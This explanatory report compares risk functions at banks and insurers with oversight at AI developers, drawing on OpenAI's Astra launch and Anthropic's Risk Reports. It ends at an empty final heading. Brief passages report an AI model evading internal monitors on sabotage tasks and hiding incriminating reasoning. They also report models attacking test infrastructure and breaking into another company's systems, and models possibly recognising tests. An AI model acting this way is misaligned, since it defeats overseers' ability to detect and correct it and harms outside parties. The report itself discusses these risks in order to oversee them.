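# Chief risk officers and risk oversight functions inside AI developers

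## Risk functions and how AI developers are organised

A risk function is the part of a company that oversees the risks the rest of the company takes. The law requires banks and insurers to have one that is independent of the staff who lend, trade or sell policies, and a chief risk officer (CRO) usually leads it. Companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also take large risks, although much of the worst harm would fall on people outside the company. They have set up officers, committees and teams to manage these risks, with various names and varying degrees of independence from the people who build the models.

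### A decision about one model

The arrangement matters most when a test result worries the testers shortly before a new model's launch, and somebody has to decide whether to go ahead. OpenAI faced this choice with its next model, Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, the higher of the two levels in its safety policy. A model at that level can, for instance, find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and write working attacks on them without human help.

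OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) on its latest models intended for release, and a longer hold on its largest planned run. The reasons included the Astra result and a separate incident in which other OpenAI models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a cybersecurity test.

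By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra met the Critical threshold and, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), that the safeguards were good enough for release. It released the model two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the launch, listed the company's remaining concerns: Astra could sometimes evade the internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out certain sabotage tasks, and it was less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its written reasoning.

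OpenAI wrote all four announcements as "we" and did not say who made the decisions. Its standing rules, set out in the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), are more specific. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, recommends the safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees these decisions. Below the board, the people who run the business therefore make the final decision. Whether this arrangement is sound depends on each body's role, which is usually analysed using the three lines model.

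### The three lines model

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional body for auditors who work inside organisations, maintains the model. It published the current version as a position paper (IIA, 2020) and updated it in 2024.

In a bank, for example, the lending desk belongs to the first line because it makes the loans and so owns the risk that borrowers will not repay. The second line sets lending limits, checks that the desk keeps to them, helps with difficult cases and objects when a loan looks too risky. Internal audit, the third line, checks the work of both and reports to the board. The board decides how much risk the bank may take, delegates the running of the business to management, and oversees the result.

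The IIA defines the lines as roles rather than departments, so a team or even one person may hold both first-line and second-line roles. Responsibility for managing risk stays with the first line however large the second line grows, so a head of research who refers a dangerous model to a risk officer is still responsible for managing its risk. The second line is also part of management. Because its staff support and challenge management's decisions from within, the IIA regards them as "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines. A company can give them some independence by having the chief risk officer report directly to the board, as the law requires for some regulated financial firms.

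In the Astra case, the researchers who trained the model and the managers who prepared its launch were the first line. The Safety Advisory Group did second-line work. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes its members as internal safety leaders from across the company. Their advice can range from approving a deployment to asking for more tests or stronger protections. Some of them may well lead teams that worked on the safeguards under review, which the IIA's model permits. The second line's job is to challenge the first, but the IIA's model doesn't specify who prevails when they disagree, so each company decides how much a challenge can stop.

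### Thresholds, residual risk and appetite

A safety framework, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, is a developer's published policy for assessing and reducing severe risks from its models. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, identified twelve companies with such a policy. Nine of the twelve gave conditions for holding back a model's release, and eight for halting its development.

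Most of these policies are based on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model requires stronger safeguards. For example, one threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the point at which a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons.

Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. When OpenAI tested Astra with jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's refusals), the model refused 91.5% of the forbidden cyber requests, so other safeguards would have to catch the remaining 8.5%.

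Risk appetite is the amount and kind of risk a board has decided the company may take. An AI developer's board might accept that a released model will sometimes give wrong answers about medicine, but rule out any release that would noticeably help an amateur build a biological weapon.

Developers tend to be more explicit about risk thresholds than about risk appetite. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It makes release depend on whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of such harm. Whoever interprets "sufficiently" largely sets the company's risk appetite for that release. The IIA assigns the job of setting risk appetite to the board, but at OpenAI the advisory group and the leadership decide first, and the board committee oversees their decisions.

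Other developers make the same kind of judgement under other names. Google DeepMind (2025) includes "explicit determinations of risk acceptability" in its assessments. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document on legal requirements, has sections on accepting risk and on who is responsible for managing it.

Until 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to reduce the absolute risk from its models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. The current version separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic now explains in its risk reports whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. It argues that if a careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. This argument has some merit, since the danger to the public depends on what every developer does.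 But a risk officer will find it harder to hold the company to a limit that takes competitors' conduct into account.

### Who the frontier developers are

A frontier developer is, loosely, a company that trains models at or near the limit of what AI can do. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law, defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations. The law requires "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million including affiliates, to write, publish and follow a safety framework. METR's list of companies with published policies has no such cut-off. It ranges from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA to Cohere, G42, Magic and Naver.

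Ownership varies a good deal within this group. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose board also oversees search, advertising and cloud computing. OpenAI's board has its own Safety and Security Committee. Alongside its board, Anthropic has the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. In April 2026, Anthropic authorised the trust to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers, and required regular briefings to the trust (Anthropic, 2026).

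Banks have much less freedom than AI developers to design their own risk oversight. Governments wrote rules for banks' boards and risk functions, including the duties of the chief risk officer, to protect depositors and the financial system. AI developers grew out of research laboratories and software companies, which had no comparable rules. Some founders added unusual bodies, such as the trust, so that investors would not have sole control. Companies can also change the arrangements they designed themselves. Anthropic, for example, put five versions of its policy into effect between February and July 2026.

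### Which teams belong in which line

*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) describes how an AI company could fill the three lines. Its author, Jonas Schuett, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, was concerned more with harm to individuals and society than with losses to the company. The table outlines his allocation.

| Line | Teams and people | Main tasks |
|---|---|---|
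| First | Research and product teams, under research leads or product managers and ultimately the chief technology or chief scientific officer | Build the models; identify, estimate and reduce their risks; inform the board |
| Second | Risk management team under a chief risk officer; legal and compliance team | Draft policies, supply expertise, monitor and challenge the first line |
| Third | Internal audit, in some companies with help from an ethics board | Check the other two lines for the board |

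Research counts as first-line work here even before there is a customer. That suits AI developers because a model can do damage before anyone outside the company has access to it, as the Hugging Face incident showed. Schuett assigns the lowest level of responsibility to the person in charge of a single product or research project. He advises against dividing responsibility at the top between several executives because it is easily diluted when shared.

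Schuett's advice for the second line depends on the company. Most big technology companies already had risk management teams, but these dealt mainly with business risks such as lawsuits and damage to reputation. Schuett would widen their remit to cover AI risks, because if a company created a separate AI risk team, each team could assume that the other was handling a problem. He expects the chief risk officer at such a company to be the single person accountable for the risk management process. Smaller research laboratories usually had no risk team and would have to create one or give the work to people in other teams.

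Schuett counts a company's lawyers as first line if they are responsible for ensuring that it complies with the law, and as second line if they only give opinions and have no power to decide.

### Why safety teams are hard to place

The people who test models for dangerous abilities, and those who research how to make models safer, are the hardest to place in the three lines. Schuett notes that technical safety, ethics, policy and governance teams could take on second-line work but rarely think of themselves as responsible for risk management, and he suggests that companies should "arguably" avoid giving them the role. Yet much of what such teams do appears in more than one line of his scheme, so the name of a task does not determine which line it belongs to. The first line may run penetration tests, in which testers try to break into a system. The second line advises on red teaming, which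 means attacking a model or its safeguards to find weaknesses, and on how to make language models more truthful. The third line may hire its own red team to look for what the others missed.

OpenAI's work on Astra shows why it is difficult to separate risk oversight from product development. The company trained the model to refuse harmful cyber requests and to stay within the limits of its assigned task. This is product development, because the refusals ship with the model and customers notice when they are too strict. OpenAI also built a test to see whether a model given very hard hacking exercises would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving them. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the runs that simulated the original exercise, and Astra never did. A bad result is a reason to question the launch, but it also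 helps the people training the next version. If the same people do the training and the testing, they are evaluating their own work.

Moving all the testers into a separate risk department would also have a drawback. Schuett reports a common complaint about the model in finance, that second-line staff lack the skill to challenge the first line. At an AI developer, the safety teams have much of that skill, and they may lose it if they stop working closely with the AI models.

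Schuett's test for lawyers is only partly useful for sorting AI teams into the first and second lines. It puts a team that measures a model and reports the result in the second line, and a team that trains refusals in the first. But OpenAI now has an alignment evaluation (a check on whether a model behaves as intended) that can block Astra and similar models from internal use. The test would put the evaluators in the first line because of this power, although blocking is close to what one would want from a strong second line. It seems more useful to ask whether the people reporting a result helped produce what they measured. The IIA already applies such a rule to auditors, who do not vouch for activities they run or have recently run.

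Sometimes a company deliberately gives its risk and research teams the same duty. Under the monitoring rules that OpenAI described in August, a likely breach of a critical security boundary triggers an alert to the safety, security and research teams together. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. Sharing this duty among everyone who understands the system makes sense when they have only half an hour to act. A launch decision allows weeks, and sharing it in the same way would leave it unclear whose objection counts.

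## What a chief risk officer does in a bank

Bank regulators require large banks to put one senior manager, the chief risk officer (CRO), in charge of overseeing risk, to make it clear whose objection counts. The CRO helps the board decide how much risk the bank may take, sets limits for each part of the business based on that decision, and tells the board when someone exceeds them. The rules also cover the CRO's pay and dismissal, because a CRO would find it hard to object to a trade if the head of trading could fire them for it.

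### How the role spread

Before the 1990s, banks mostly handled different kinds of risk in separate departments. One dealt with credit risk, the chance that borrowers will not repay, and another with market risk, the chance that prices will move against the bank. Accounts of the CRO's role usually begin with James Lam, who took the title in 1993 at GE Capital, the finance arm of General Electric, and oversaw several kinds of risk together. Other financial companies voluntarily copied the post.

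After the 2008 financial crisis, governments began to require formal risk oversight at large banks. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, started a programme of "heightened expectations" for large banks in 2010 and turned it into formal guidelines in 2014 (OCC, 2025). The Dodd-Frank Act, the main US banking law to follow the crisis, required a risk committee of the board at banks with at least $10 billion in assets and a chief risk officer (CRO) at those with at least $50 billion, according to Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer*. The committee threshold has since risen to $50 billion.

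JPMorgan Chase already had both in 2012, when it lost $6 billion on a flawed trading strategy at its London investment office. The office also had its own CRO and risk staff. Jamie Dimon, the bank's chief executive, told a Senate committee that the office had misinformed senior management. The case shows that a CRO at head office can do little when the trading floor reports wrong figures, but one case can't settle whether CROs make banks safer, a question researchers have since studied.

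### The rules and the banks they cover

The international standard comes from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors. Its decisions have no legal force, and it relies on its members to carry them out. Its *Corporate governance principles for banks* (2015) are still current. In February 2026 the Committee published a draft, *Basel Consolidated Guidelines* (2026), that reorganises its guidance, including these principles. It invited comments until 26 June and did not intend to add new expectations. The details below come from this draft.

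Two sets of US rules overlap. The Federal Reserve's *Risk-management and risk committee requirements* (2023), part of its Regulation YY, applies to bank holding companies (companies that own banks) with at least $100 billion in assets, and a parallel section covers those with $50 billion to $100 billion. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) has its own guidelines, known as the heightened standards, for national banks with at least $50 billion in assets. These guidelines use the title "Chief Risk Executive" and allow a bank to have more than one.

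In the European Union, Article 76 of the Capital Requirements Directive sets the basic duties, and member states write them into national law. The European Banking Authority (EBA) adds detailed guidelines. The table compares the four sets of rules.

| | Basel Committee | Federal Reserve | OCC | EU, Article 76 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seniority | Senior manager with no other executive job | Must have managed risk at large, complex financial firms | One level below the chief executive | Independent senior manager with distinct responsibility for risk |
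| Reporting and access | Reports directly to the board or its risk committee | Reports directly to both the risk committee and the chief executive | Unrestricted access to the board and its committees | Direct access to the board in its supervisory role |
| Pay | Board or risk committee approves it | Must be consistent with an objective assessment of risk | Board or risk committee approves it | Covered elsewhere in the directive |
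| Removal | Board or risk committee approves it; the bank announces it publicly | No provision | Board or risk committee approves it | Board must approve it beforehand in its supervisory role |

The last column uses the term "supervisory role" because countries structure bank boards differently. In some, such as Germany, a bank has a separate supervisory board with no executives on it. In others, a single board both manages the bank and supervises its management, and the rule applies to its supervisory work.

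### Mandate

A CRO's mandate covers the whole bank. Under Regulation YY, the CRO oversees the setting of company-wide risk limits, checks that the business keeps to them, and monitors and tests the controls. The CRO must also report emerging risks and weaknesses in risk management to the risk committee, and get those weaknesses fixed promptly.

The OCC lists seven kinds of risk that a bank's framework should cover: credit, interest rate, liquidity, price, operational, compliance and strategic risk. Liquidity risk is the chance that the bank will run short of cash even though its assets are worth more than its debts. Operational risk includes failed computer systems and fraud by staff. The OCC removed reputation risk from the list in April 2026 as part of a rule against its use by regulators. The Basel Committee still wants banks to assess reputation risk, which it gives as an example of a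 risk that is harder to quantify.

The Basel Committee also gives the CRO a part in major decisions, such as strategy, capital planning, new products and the design of pay. But it notes that a CRO who approves a loan as a member of the bank's credit committee may find it awkward to criticize that loan later. Some banks therefore let the CRO veto loans on the committee but not approve them.

### Seniority, access and separation from the business

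A CRO needs high rank because the job includes challenging the heads of profitable departments. The OCC's standards place the CRO one level below the chief executive and bar anyone who runs a front-line unit from overseeing the risk function. The OCC's definition of a front-line unit covers departments that earn revenue or cut costs, as well as those that provide operational support or technology to the rest of the bank.

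The Basel Committee's main safeguard is a rule against "dual hatting", or holding two senior jobs at once. A chief financial officer, for example, should not also be the CRO. If a small bank has no choice, the two jobs should be compatible. The CRO should not manage any business that earns revenue, and risk staff should not help generate revenue.

The committee expects risk staff to know the bank's markets and products, and some banks rotate people between trading or lending and risk management. People who rotate should not oversee activities that they used to run or helped to approve. The IIA applies a similar rule to auditors.

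The rules differ most on whom the CRO reports to. The Basel Committee wants the CRO to report to the board or its risk committee, and to be able to meet them without executive directors in the room. The Federal Reserve requires the CRO to report to both the risk committee and the chief executive. Reporting to both keeps the CRO on the management team, where they are more likely to hear about plans early, and lets them take a problem to the directors without asking the chief executive first.

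The OCC requires a bank's risk function to tell the chief executive and the board or its risk committee when its assessment differs significantly from a front-line unit's. It must also tell the board or the committee when its assessment differs from the chief executive's, or when the chief executive ignores the bank's risk rules or fails to hold front-line units to them.

### Pay and dismissal

A CRO whose bonus depended on trading profits would lose money by restraining the traders. The Basel Committee therefore wants banks to set risk staff's pay independently of the business lines they oversee, and to judge their performance mainly on the goals of their own function. Under its draft, the board or risk committee would also approve the CRO's budget. Otherwise, a chief executive could weaken the risk function by cutting its staff.

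Regulation YY has a looser test for pay, and leaves the bank to work out which incentives are consistent with an objective assessment of risk. It has no rule on dismissal. Under the Basel principles, a chief executive who wanted to remove a difficult CRO would have to persuade the directors, and the bank should disclose the removal publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

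The US rules on dismissal may soon cover far fewer banks. In December 2025 the OCC proposed raising the threshold for its heightened standards from $50 billion to $700 billion in assets. The OCC estimates that this would cut the number of covered banks from 38 to eight, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). The OCC argued that the change would reduce the burden on smaller banks and focus the standards on the banks that pose the greatest risk to the banking system. It could still apply the standards to a smaller bank with highly complex or unusually risky operations.

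The OCC (2026) had not listed the proposal among its final rules by early September, and the guidelines still had the $50 billion threshold in late August. If the OCC adopts the proposal, the guideline that a board approve the CRO's removal and pay would normally no longer apply to a national bank with $200 billion in assets. Regulation YY would still require the bank's holding company to have a CRO who reports to the risk committee, but it would not stop the chief executive from dismissing that CRO without the board's approval.

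European regulators have been adding detail to their guidelines on internal governance. The EBA (2025) consulted from August to November 2025 on revisions that reflect recent amendments to Directive 2013/36/EU. Under the draft, each board member, senior manager and holder of a key function would have a written statement of their role. PwC's *Consultation Paper on Draft revised guidelines on internal governance under Directive 2013/36/EU* adds that the draft ties independence to adequate powers and standing, and to direct access to the supervisory side of the board when a problem arises.

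### Daily work

A CRO's department mostly sets limits, measures risks and compares the two. The board first approves a statement of its risk appetite, in words and numbers. The CRO then divides the total risk this allows into limits for individual businesses, types of risk and sometimes single borrowers. The OCC expects the individual units' limits to add up to no more than the board's total.

To compare a bond desk with a currency desk, the risk staff need a common measure. A widely used one is value at risk, an estimate of the loss that a set of positions should exceed only rarely. If a desk's one-day value at risk is $3 million at the 99% level, it should lose more than $3 million on about one trading day in a hundred. The staff can later check the estimate against actual results, which is called backtesting. A year has about 250 trading days, so two or three losses above $3 million would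 be normal, while ten would suggest that the estimate is too low.

The Basel Committee expects banks to backtest their models regularly and to tell the board about the models' assumptions and weaknesses. US agencies have had separate guidance on the use of models for years. They replaced it in 2026 with a version that varies more with each bank's circumstances, according to Gibson Dunn's *Monthly Bank Regulatory Report (April 2026)* (2026).

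Value at risk indicates little about how bad the rare days could be, so banks also run stress tests, which estimate their losses in an imagined crisis. Some of the most detailed rules concern cash. Under the Federal Reserve's *12 CFR Part 252*, which contains Regulation YY, a large bank holding company must update its short-term cash-flow projections every day. The largest must test at least monthly whether they could survive a market crisis, a crisis at the company itself, and both together. The tests cover overnight, 30-day, 90-day and one-year periods, and the company must hold enough cash and easily sold assets to cover the 30-day shortfall.

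The CRO has to approve the assumptions behind these tests, and those assumptions can matter more than the arithmetic. Suppose a bank holds $300 billion of deposits and assumes that customers would withdraw 10% of them in a crisis month. Leaving other cash flows aside, it needs a buffer of $30 billion. If it assumes 5%, it needs only $15 billion and can invest the other $15 billion more profitably. The business therefore has a reason to prefer the lower figure. A review team independent of the staff who raise the bank's funding must evaluate the tests and their assumptions at least once a year.

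The CRO reports the results to the board's risk committee, which must meet and review the CRO's reports at least quarterly. The Basel Committee wants these reports to cover the bank's main exposures, its stress test results and how much of its risk limits it has used, and to be short enough for directors to take in. The CRO should report urgent matters without waiting for the next quarterly report.

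### When a trading desk breaks its limit

Suppose a bank's board will accept trading losses of up to $50 million in a quarter. One of the limits set under this total allows the government bond desk to lose no more than $5 million in a day. The desk owns $500 million of bonds that would lose about 8% of their value, or $40 million, if interest rates rose by one percentage point. A rise of a hundredth of a point would therefore cost the desk about $400,000.

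One morning rates rise by 0.10 points and the desk loses $4 million, or 80% of its $5 million limit. An automatic warning goes to the head of the desk and to the risk manager who covers it. By the close, rates are up 0.15 points and the loss is $6 million, so the head of the desk has to report the breach.

The risk manager, who works for the CRO, recalculates the loss using prices from outside the desk, because traders who valued their own bonds could report a loss of $4.9 million and avoid the breach. The $6 million figure is correct. The loss is 20% over the limit, and this bank requires any breach of more than 10% to be reported to the CRO on the same day.

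The CRO has to consider how much more the bank could lose. Its trading losses for the quarter are $30 million, including the latest $6 million. If rates rose by another full point, the desk would lose about $40 million more, bringing the total to $70 million, well above the board's limit. If the desk first sold $300 million of its bonds, the same rise would cost it only $16 million, for a total of $46 million. The CRO tells the desk to sell that amount by the end of the next day. Under the Basel Committee's guidance, the risk function may in some cases direct the business to reduce or hedge a risk.

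The head of the desk expects rates to fall back and does not want to sell at a loss. As a compromise, the chief executive proposes selling $200 million and keeping $300 million. The loss in the stress test would then be $24 million, for a total of $54 million. The CRO still objects because the total exceeds the board's limit by $4 million.

Under the OCC's standards, the CRO must now take a significant disagreement like this to the board or its risk committee. The directors see both proposals, with the projected losses of $46 million and $54 million. They can insist on the larger sale, but they may well side with the chief executive and knowingly accept the extra risk for a time. In that case, the Basel Committee expects the risk function to keep monitoring the position.

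The OCC expects a bank to grade breaches by severity, set rules for when to tell the board, internal audit and the OCC, and describe in writing how it resolved each breach. A breach must have consequences that reflect its size and whether the desk has had earlier breaches.

The loss limit did not prevent the $6 million loss because it takes effect only after money has been lost. Banks therefore also limit the size of positions, which can block a trade before any loss occurs. In this example, a position limit of $200 million would have kept the day's loss to $2.4 million.

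### What the role depends on

The CRO in the example could make a precise objection because the bank could express its exposure in dollars. Using dollars also lets the risk staff add losses on bonds to losses on currencies or loans. Market prices change daily, so the staff soon learn whether an estimate was wrong, and banks have long records of defaults and price movements. Other risks, such as fraud or damage to a bank's reputation, are harder to measure, so the Basel Committee wants banks to use judgement alongside their models.

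A bank's CRO is also subject to oversight by a supervisor, a public authority that can examine the bank's records and order it to change its practices. Supervisors can ask for the minutes of board meetings, including dissenting opinions. How closely they supervise banks depends on policy. In August 2026, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures US bank deposits, adopted rules that direct examiners to focus on material financial risks (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). The rules also limit how far back examiners can look.

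Under capital rules, the CRO's figures have direct financial consequences for the bank. A bank's capital is roughly the amount by which its assets exceed its debts, and it absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose money. Regulators require more capital for riskier assets. The Basel Committee defines a bank's risk capacity, the most risk it can take, partly by how much capital it has. The board has to set the bank's risk appetite within that capacity.

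US agencies were revising these requirements in 2026. In March they proposed a new capital rule for market risk, which would apply to all firms with enough trading activity, according to the law firm Debevoise (2026). The Federal Reserve (2026) also proposed to change how it measures the risk that the largest banks pose to the financial system, which determines how much extra capital they must hold. Because of capital requirements, a trading desk that takes a riskier position can use up capital that the bank could have put behind other loans or trades, so the finance department has its own reason to ask whether the position is worth keeping.

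## The insurer's risk function and its own risk assessment as a template

Insurers in the European Union have a risk function much like a bank's. They must also assess their own risks in writing, using their own assumptions, and send the results to their supervisor. This is called the own risk and solvency assessment (ORSA). It may suit AI developers better than a bank's trading limits because it depends less on daily market prices and covers risks that a standard formula misses. Anthropic already publishes a similar assessment.

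The rules belong to Solvency II, the system that has governed EU insurers since 2016. Articles 41 to 49 of *Directive 2009/138/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009) contain the main governance duties. A Delegated Regulation of 2015 adds binding detail. The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), an EU agency that works with national supervisors, publishes guidelines on how to apply both.

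### The four key functions

Every insurer must have four "key functions": risk management, compliance, internal audit and actuarial work. Like the IIA's three lines, these are roles rather than departments, so a small insurer can often give two of them to one person. Internal audit must stay independent of the work it checks, although the regulation allows narrow exceptions.

Under *Article 269 Risk management function* (2020), part of the Delegated Regulation, risk staff help the board run the risk management system and monitor how well it works. They track the company's overall risks, report on them in detail and look for emerging ones. They also advise the board on strategy, mergers and large investments. The current EU text, in EIOPA's online rulebook, adds sustainability risks and requires close cooperation with actuaries.

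Insurers have an actuarial function, which has no direct equivalent in the bank rules. An insurer collects premiums before it pays claims, sometimes decades before, so it has to estimate what it will owe. The actuaries coordinate this estimate, check the data and methods behind it, and compare earlier estimates with actual claims. If they expected €40 million of storm claims and the insurer paid €46 million, they have to work out whether the year was unlucky or the method was wrong. They report to the board in writing at least once a year and give it their opinion on the insurer's underwriting policy and its reinsurance (cover bought from other insurers).

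The compliance function advises the board on the law and on how changes to it could affect the company.

An insurer can calculate its capital requirement with its own model instead of the standard formula if its supervisor approves the model. The risk function designs and tests this model, but the Delegated Regulation requires those who validate it to be free from the influence of those who develop and run it.

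Article 268, also in EIOPA's rulebook, requires each key function to report to the board. The function's staff can approach any employee on their own initiative, have unrestricted access to the information they need, and must promptly tell the board about any major problem. Many insurers call someone their chief risk officer, but Solvency II does not require the title. Article 258 requires at least two people to run the company, so a chief executive should not be able to act alone.

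### Fit and proper

The people who run an insurer or hold its key functions must be "fit and proper". "Fit" means they have the qualifications, knowledge and experience to manage the company soundly, and "proper" means they have a good reputation and integrity. The insurer must tell the supervisor who these people are, and notify it when replacing someone who no longer meets the standard.

Under EIOPA's guidelines, an insurer's directors should collectively understand insurance and financial markets, the company's strategy, its governance, its financial and actuarial analysis, and the relevant law. One director can therefore lack actuarial training if another has it. A similar rule for an AI developer would probably require at least one director who can judge a test for dangerous capabilities.

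### The capital requirement

An insurer calls its capital "own funds" and counts expected claims among its debts. The Solvency Capital Requirement (SCR) is the amount of own funds it needs in order to survive all but the worst one-year losses. The directive defines it as value at risk at the 99.5% level over one year. If L is the fall in own funds over the coming year, then:

P(L > SCR) = 0.5%

The insurer should therefore lose more than this amount in only about one year out of 200.

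Suppose an insurer has own funds of €150 million and a requirement of €100 million, so its coverage ratio is 150%. A severe storm and a fall in share prices then cost it €70 million. Its own funds drop to €80 million, and if the requirement stays the same, its coverage ratio falls to 80%.

The requirement may well change after such a loss. If the insurer sells its riskier investments and the requirement falls to €75 million, coverage recovers to about 107%. If it can no longer buy reinsurance and the requirement rises to €110 million, coverage is 73%.

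At 80%, the insurer still has €80 million more than it expects to owe, so it can keep paying claims. But it has to tell its supervisor immediately, submit a recovery plan within two months and normally restore its coverage within six. A lower threshold, the Minimum Capital Requirement, lies between 25% and 45% of the main requirement. An insurer that falls below it and cannot quickly recover loses its licence.

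### How the ORSA works

An insurer calculates its capital requirement with a formula or an approved model, and uses its own risk and solvency assessment (ORSA) to check whether that amount is enough. Article 45 of the European Union's Solvency II directive requires the assessment to cover the company's overall solvency needs, its continuous compliance with the capital rules, and how far its risks differ from the assumptions behind its capital requirement.

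The insurer assesses its overall solvency needs based on its own risks, the limits its board has approved and its business strategy. Suppose the board in the example wants coverage to stay at 100% or more even after the €70 million loss. The insurer then needs €170 million, €20 million more than it has. It could raise the money, keep some of its profits, or buy reinsurance that caps the loss at €50 million. It also has to account for its future plans. If it plans to expand its storm business next year and this would raise the requirement to €130 million, its coverage would fall to 115% even without a storm loss.

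For continuous compliance, the insurer must show that it would meet its capital requirements throughout its planning period, not just on the date of its accounts. It must also meet the rules on technical provisions, the money it sets aside for expected claims.

The comparison with the standard formula depends on details such as correlation. Suppose the formula gives charges of €60 million for market risk and €60 million for underwriting risk on property and similar insurance. It assumes that these two risks have a correlation of 0.25, and combines them as follows:

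√(60² + 60² + 2 × 0.25 × 60 × 60) ≈ 95

But this insurer has bought bonds from the same towns it insures against floods, so one flood could both increase its claims and reduce the value of its investments. With a correlation of 0.75, the combined figure is €112 million. The formula would understate the insurer's risk by about €17 million, and the company should explain this in its ORSA.

EIOPA's guidelines expect an ORSA at least once a year. Article 45 in EIOPA's rulebook also requires a new one without delay after any significant change in the insurer's risks. The change may come from the insurer's own decision, such as starting a new line of business or altering the reinsurance programme, or from an outside event such as a market crash. The insurer must specify in advance, in a written policy, which circumstances would trigger an unscheduled assessment.

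Under the guidelines, the board should direct how the staff carry out the assessment, challenge the results and approve them. The directive requires the insurer to use these results in its strategic decisions. Within two weeks of completing the assessment, the insurer sends the supervisor a report that covers the methods, the main assumptions and how the insurer's own estimate of its needs compares with the regulatory requirement.

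### Changes from January 2027

Directive (EU) 2025/2 amends these rules, and member states must apply the changes from 30 January 2027. The European Parliament (2024) approved the text in April 2024, before its final legal editing.

The amended law will require an ORSA every year, or every two years for many small and simple insurers. The assessment will have to consider the state of the economy and financial markets. Insurers with material exposure to climate change will also have to study at least two long-term scenarios, one with warming below 2°C and one with warming well above it. The amended law will also make it easier for small and simple insurers to combine the risk, actuarial and compliance functions. Supervisors will be able to require an insurer to remove a person who is not fit and proper.

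### An ORSA for an AI developer

No well-known proposal would require an ORSA of AI developers, and Anthropic's policy does not mention one. The closest existing document is Anthropic's Risk Report, which grew out of *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In the pilot, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues concluded that the risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe was very low but "not fully negligible". The first full Risk Report, which Anthropic published in February 2026, covers a small number of catastrophic risks.

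To assess its equivalent of overall solvency needs, an AI developer would start with its planned models and the limits its board had set. It would list the ways those models could cause severe harm, then work out what safeguards, security and staff would keep the residual risk within the limits. It would also test unfavourable assumptions, such as that a model is much more capable than expected or that someone steals a copy.

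Anthropic's policy already requires much of this. Each Risk Report must describe the main threats, the evidence about the models' abilities and behaviour, the safeguards and the remaining risk. If the company argues that its models add little to the danger from competitors' models, it must also include a comparison with those competitors and describe its efforts to promote regulation.

A Risk Report is less forward-looking than an insurer's own risk assessment. It covers models the company has deployed by a given date, with plans for future monitoring and safeguards. An insurer also has to assess the business it intends to write next year. An AI developer could similarly assess its next model before training it, although forecasts of a new model's abilities are likely to be much less accurate than forecasts of premium income.

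Continuous compliance would mean checking that the safeguards are running everywhere, including between reports. Suppose filters stop 99% of dangerous biology requests, so 10 out of 1,000 get through. If the filters are off on a channel that carries 5% of the requests, all 50 of those get through, along with about 10 of the rest. The total rises sixfold, even though the filters are as good as before.

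Something like this happened at Anthropic. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a setting meant only for internal use switched off both the biology filters and the logging of flagged traffic on the platforms where contractors give feedback on models. The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, and about 50,000 people had access. Anthropic later ran one of its models over the human side of these conversations. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, most of them from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate testing. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. But the February report did not cover these platforms as a source of risk, and in August Anthropic raised its February risk rating from very low to low. A check designed like the ORSA would have examined whether the safeguards covered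 every way of using the models, although it could have missed the same platforms.

The part of the ORSA about the standard formula is harder to apply to AI developers, because they have no official formula. The nearest equivalents are their capability tests and thresholds. A developer could set out what these assume and where its own models depart from the assumptions. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* does some of this. The limitations it lists include the possibility that models recognise tests more often, and have stronger hidden abilities, than the company believes. Anthropic also disclosed that its clearest research tests no longer register improvements.

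Developers can also rewrite their own thresholds, whereas an insurer needs its supervisor's approval to replace the standard formula. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. In its example, a year's progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power, so doubling the rate would require an 81-fold increase in one year. In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that a model would not meet this threshold if overall progress stayed constant, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. The change is defensible because the company wants the threshold to capture the start of runaway improvement. Anthropic also changed its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons from AI that can "significantly help" attackers to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. According to The Next Web, the company acknowledges that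 its models may significantly help such attackers but says they do not meet the new threshold.

### Timing and triggers

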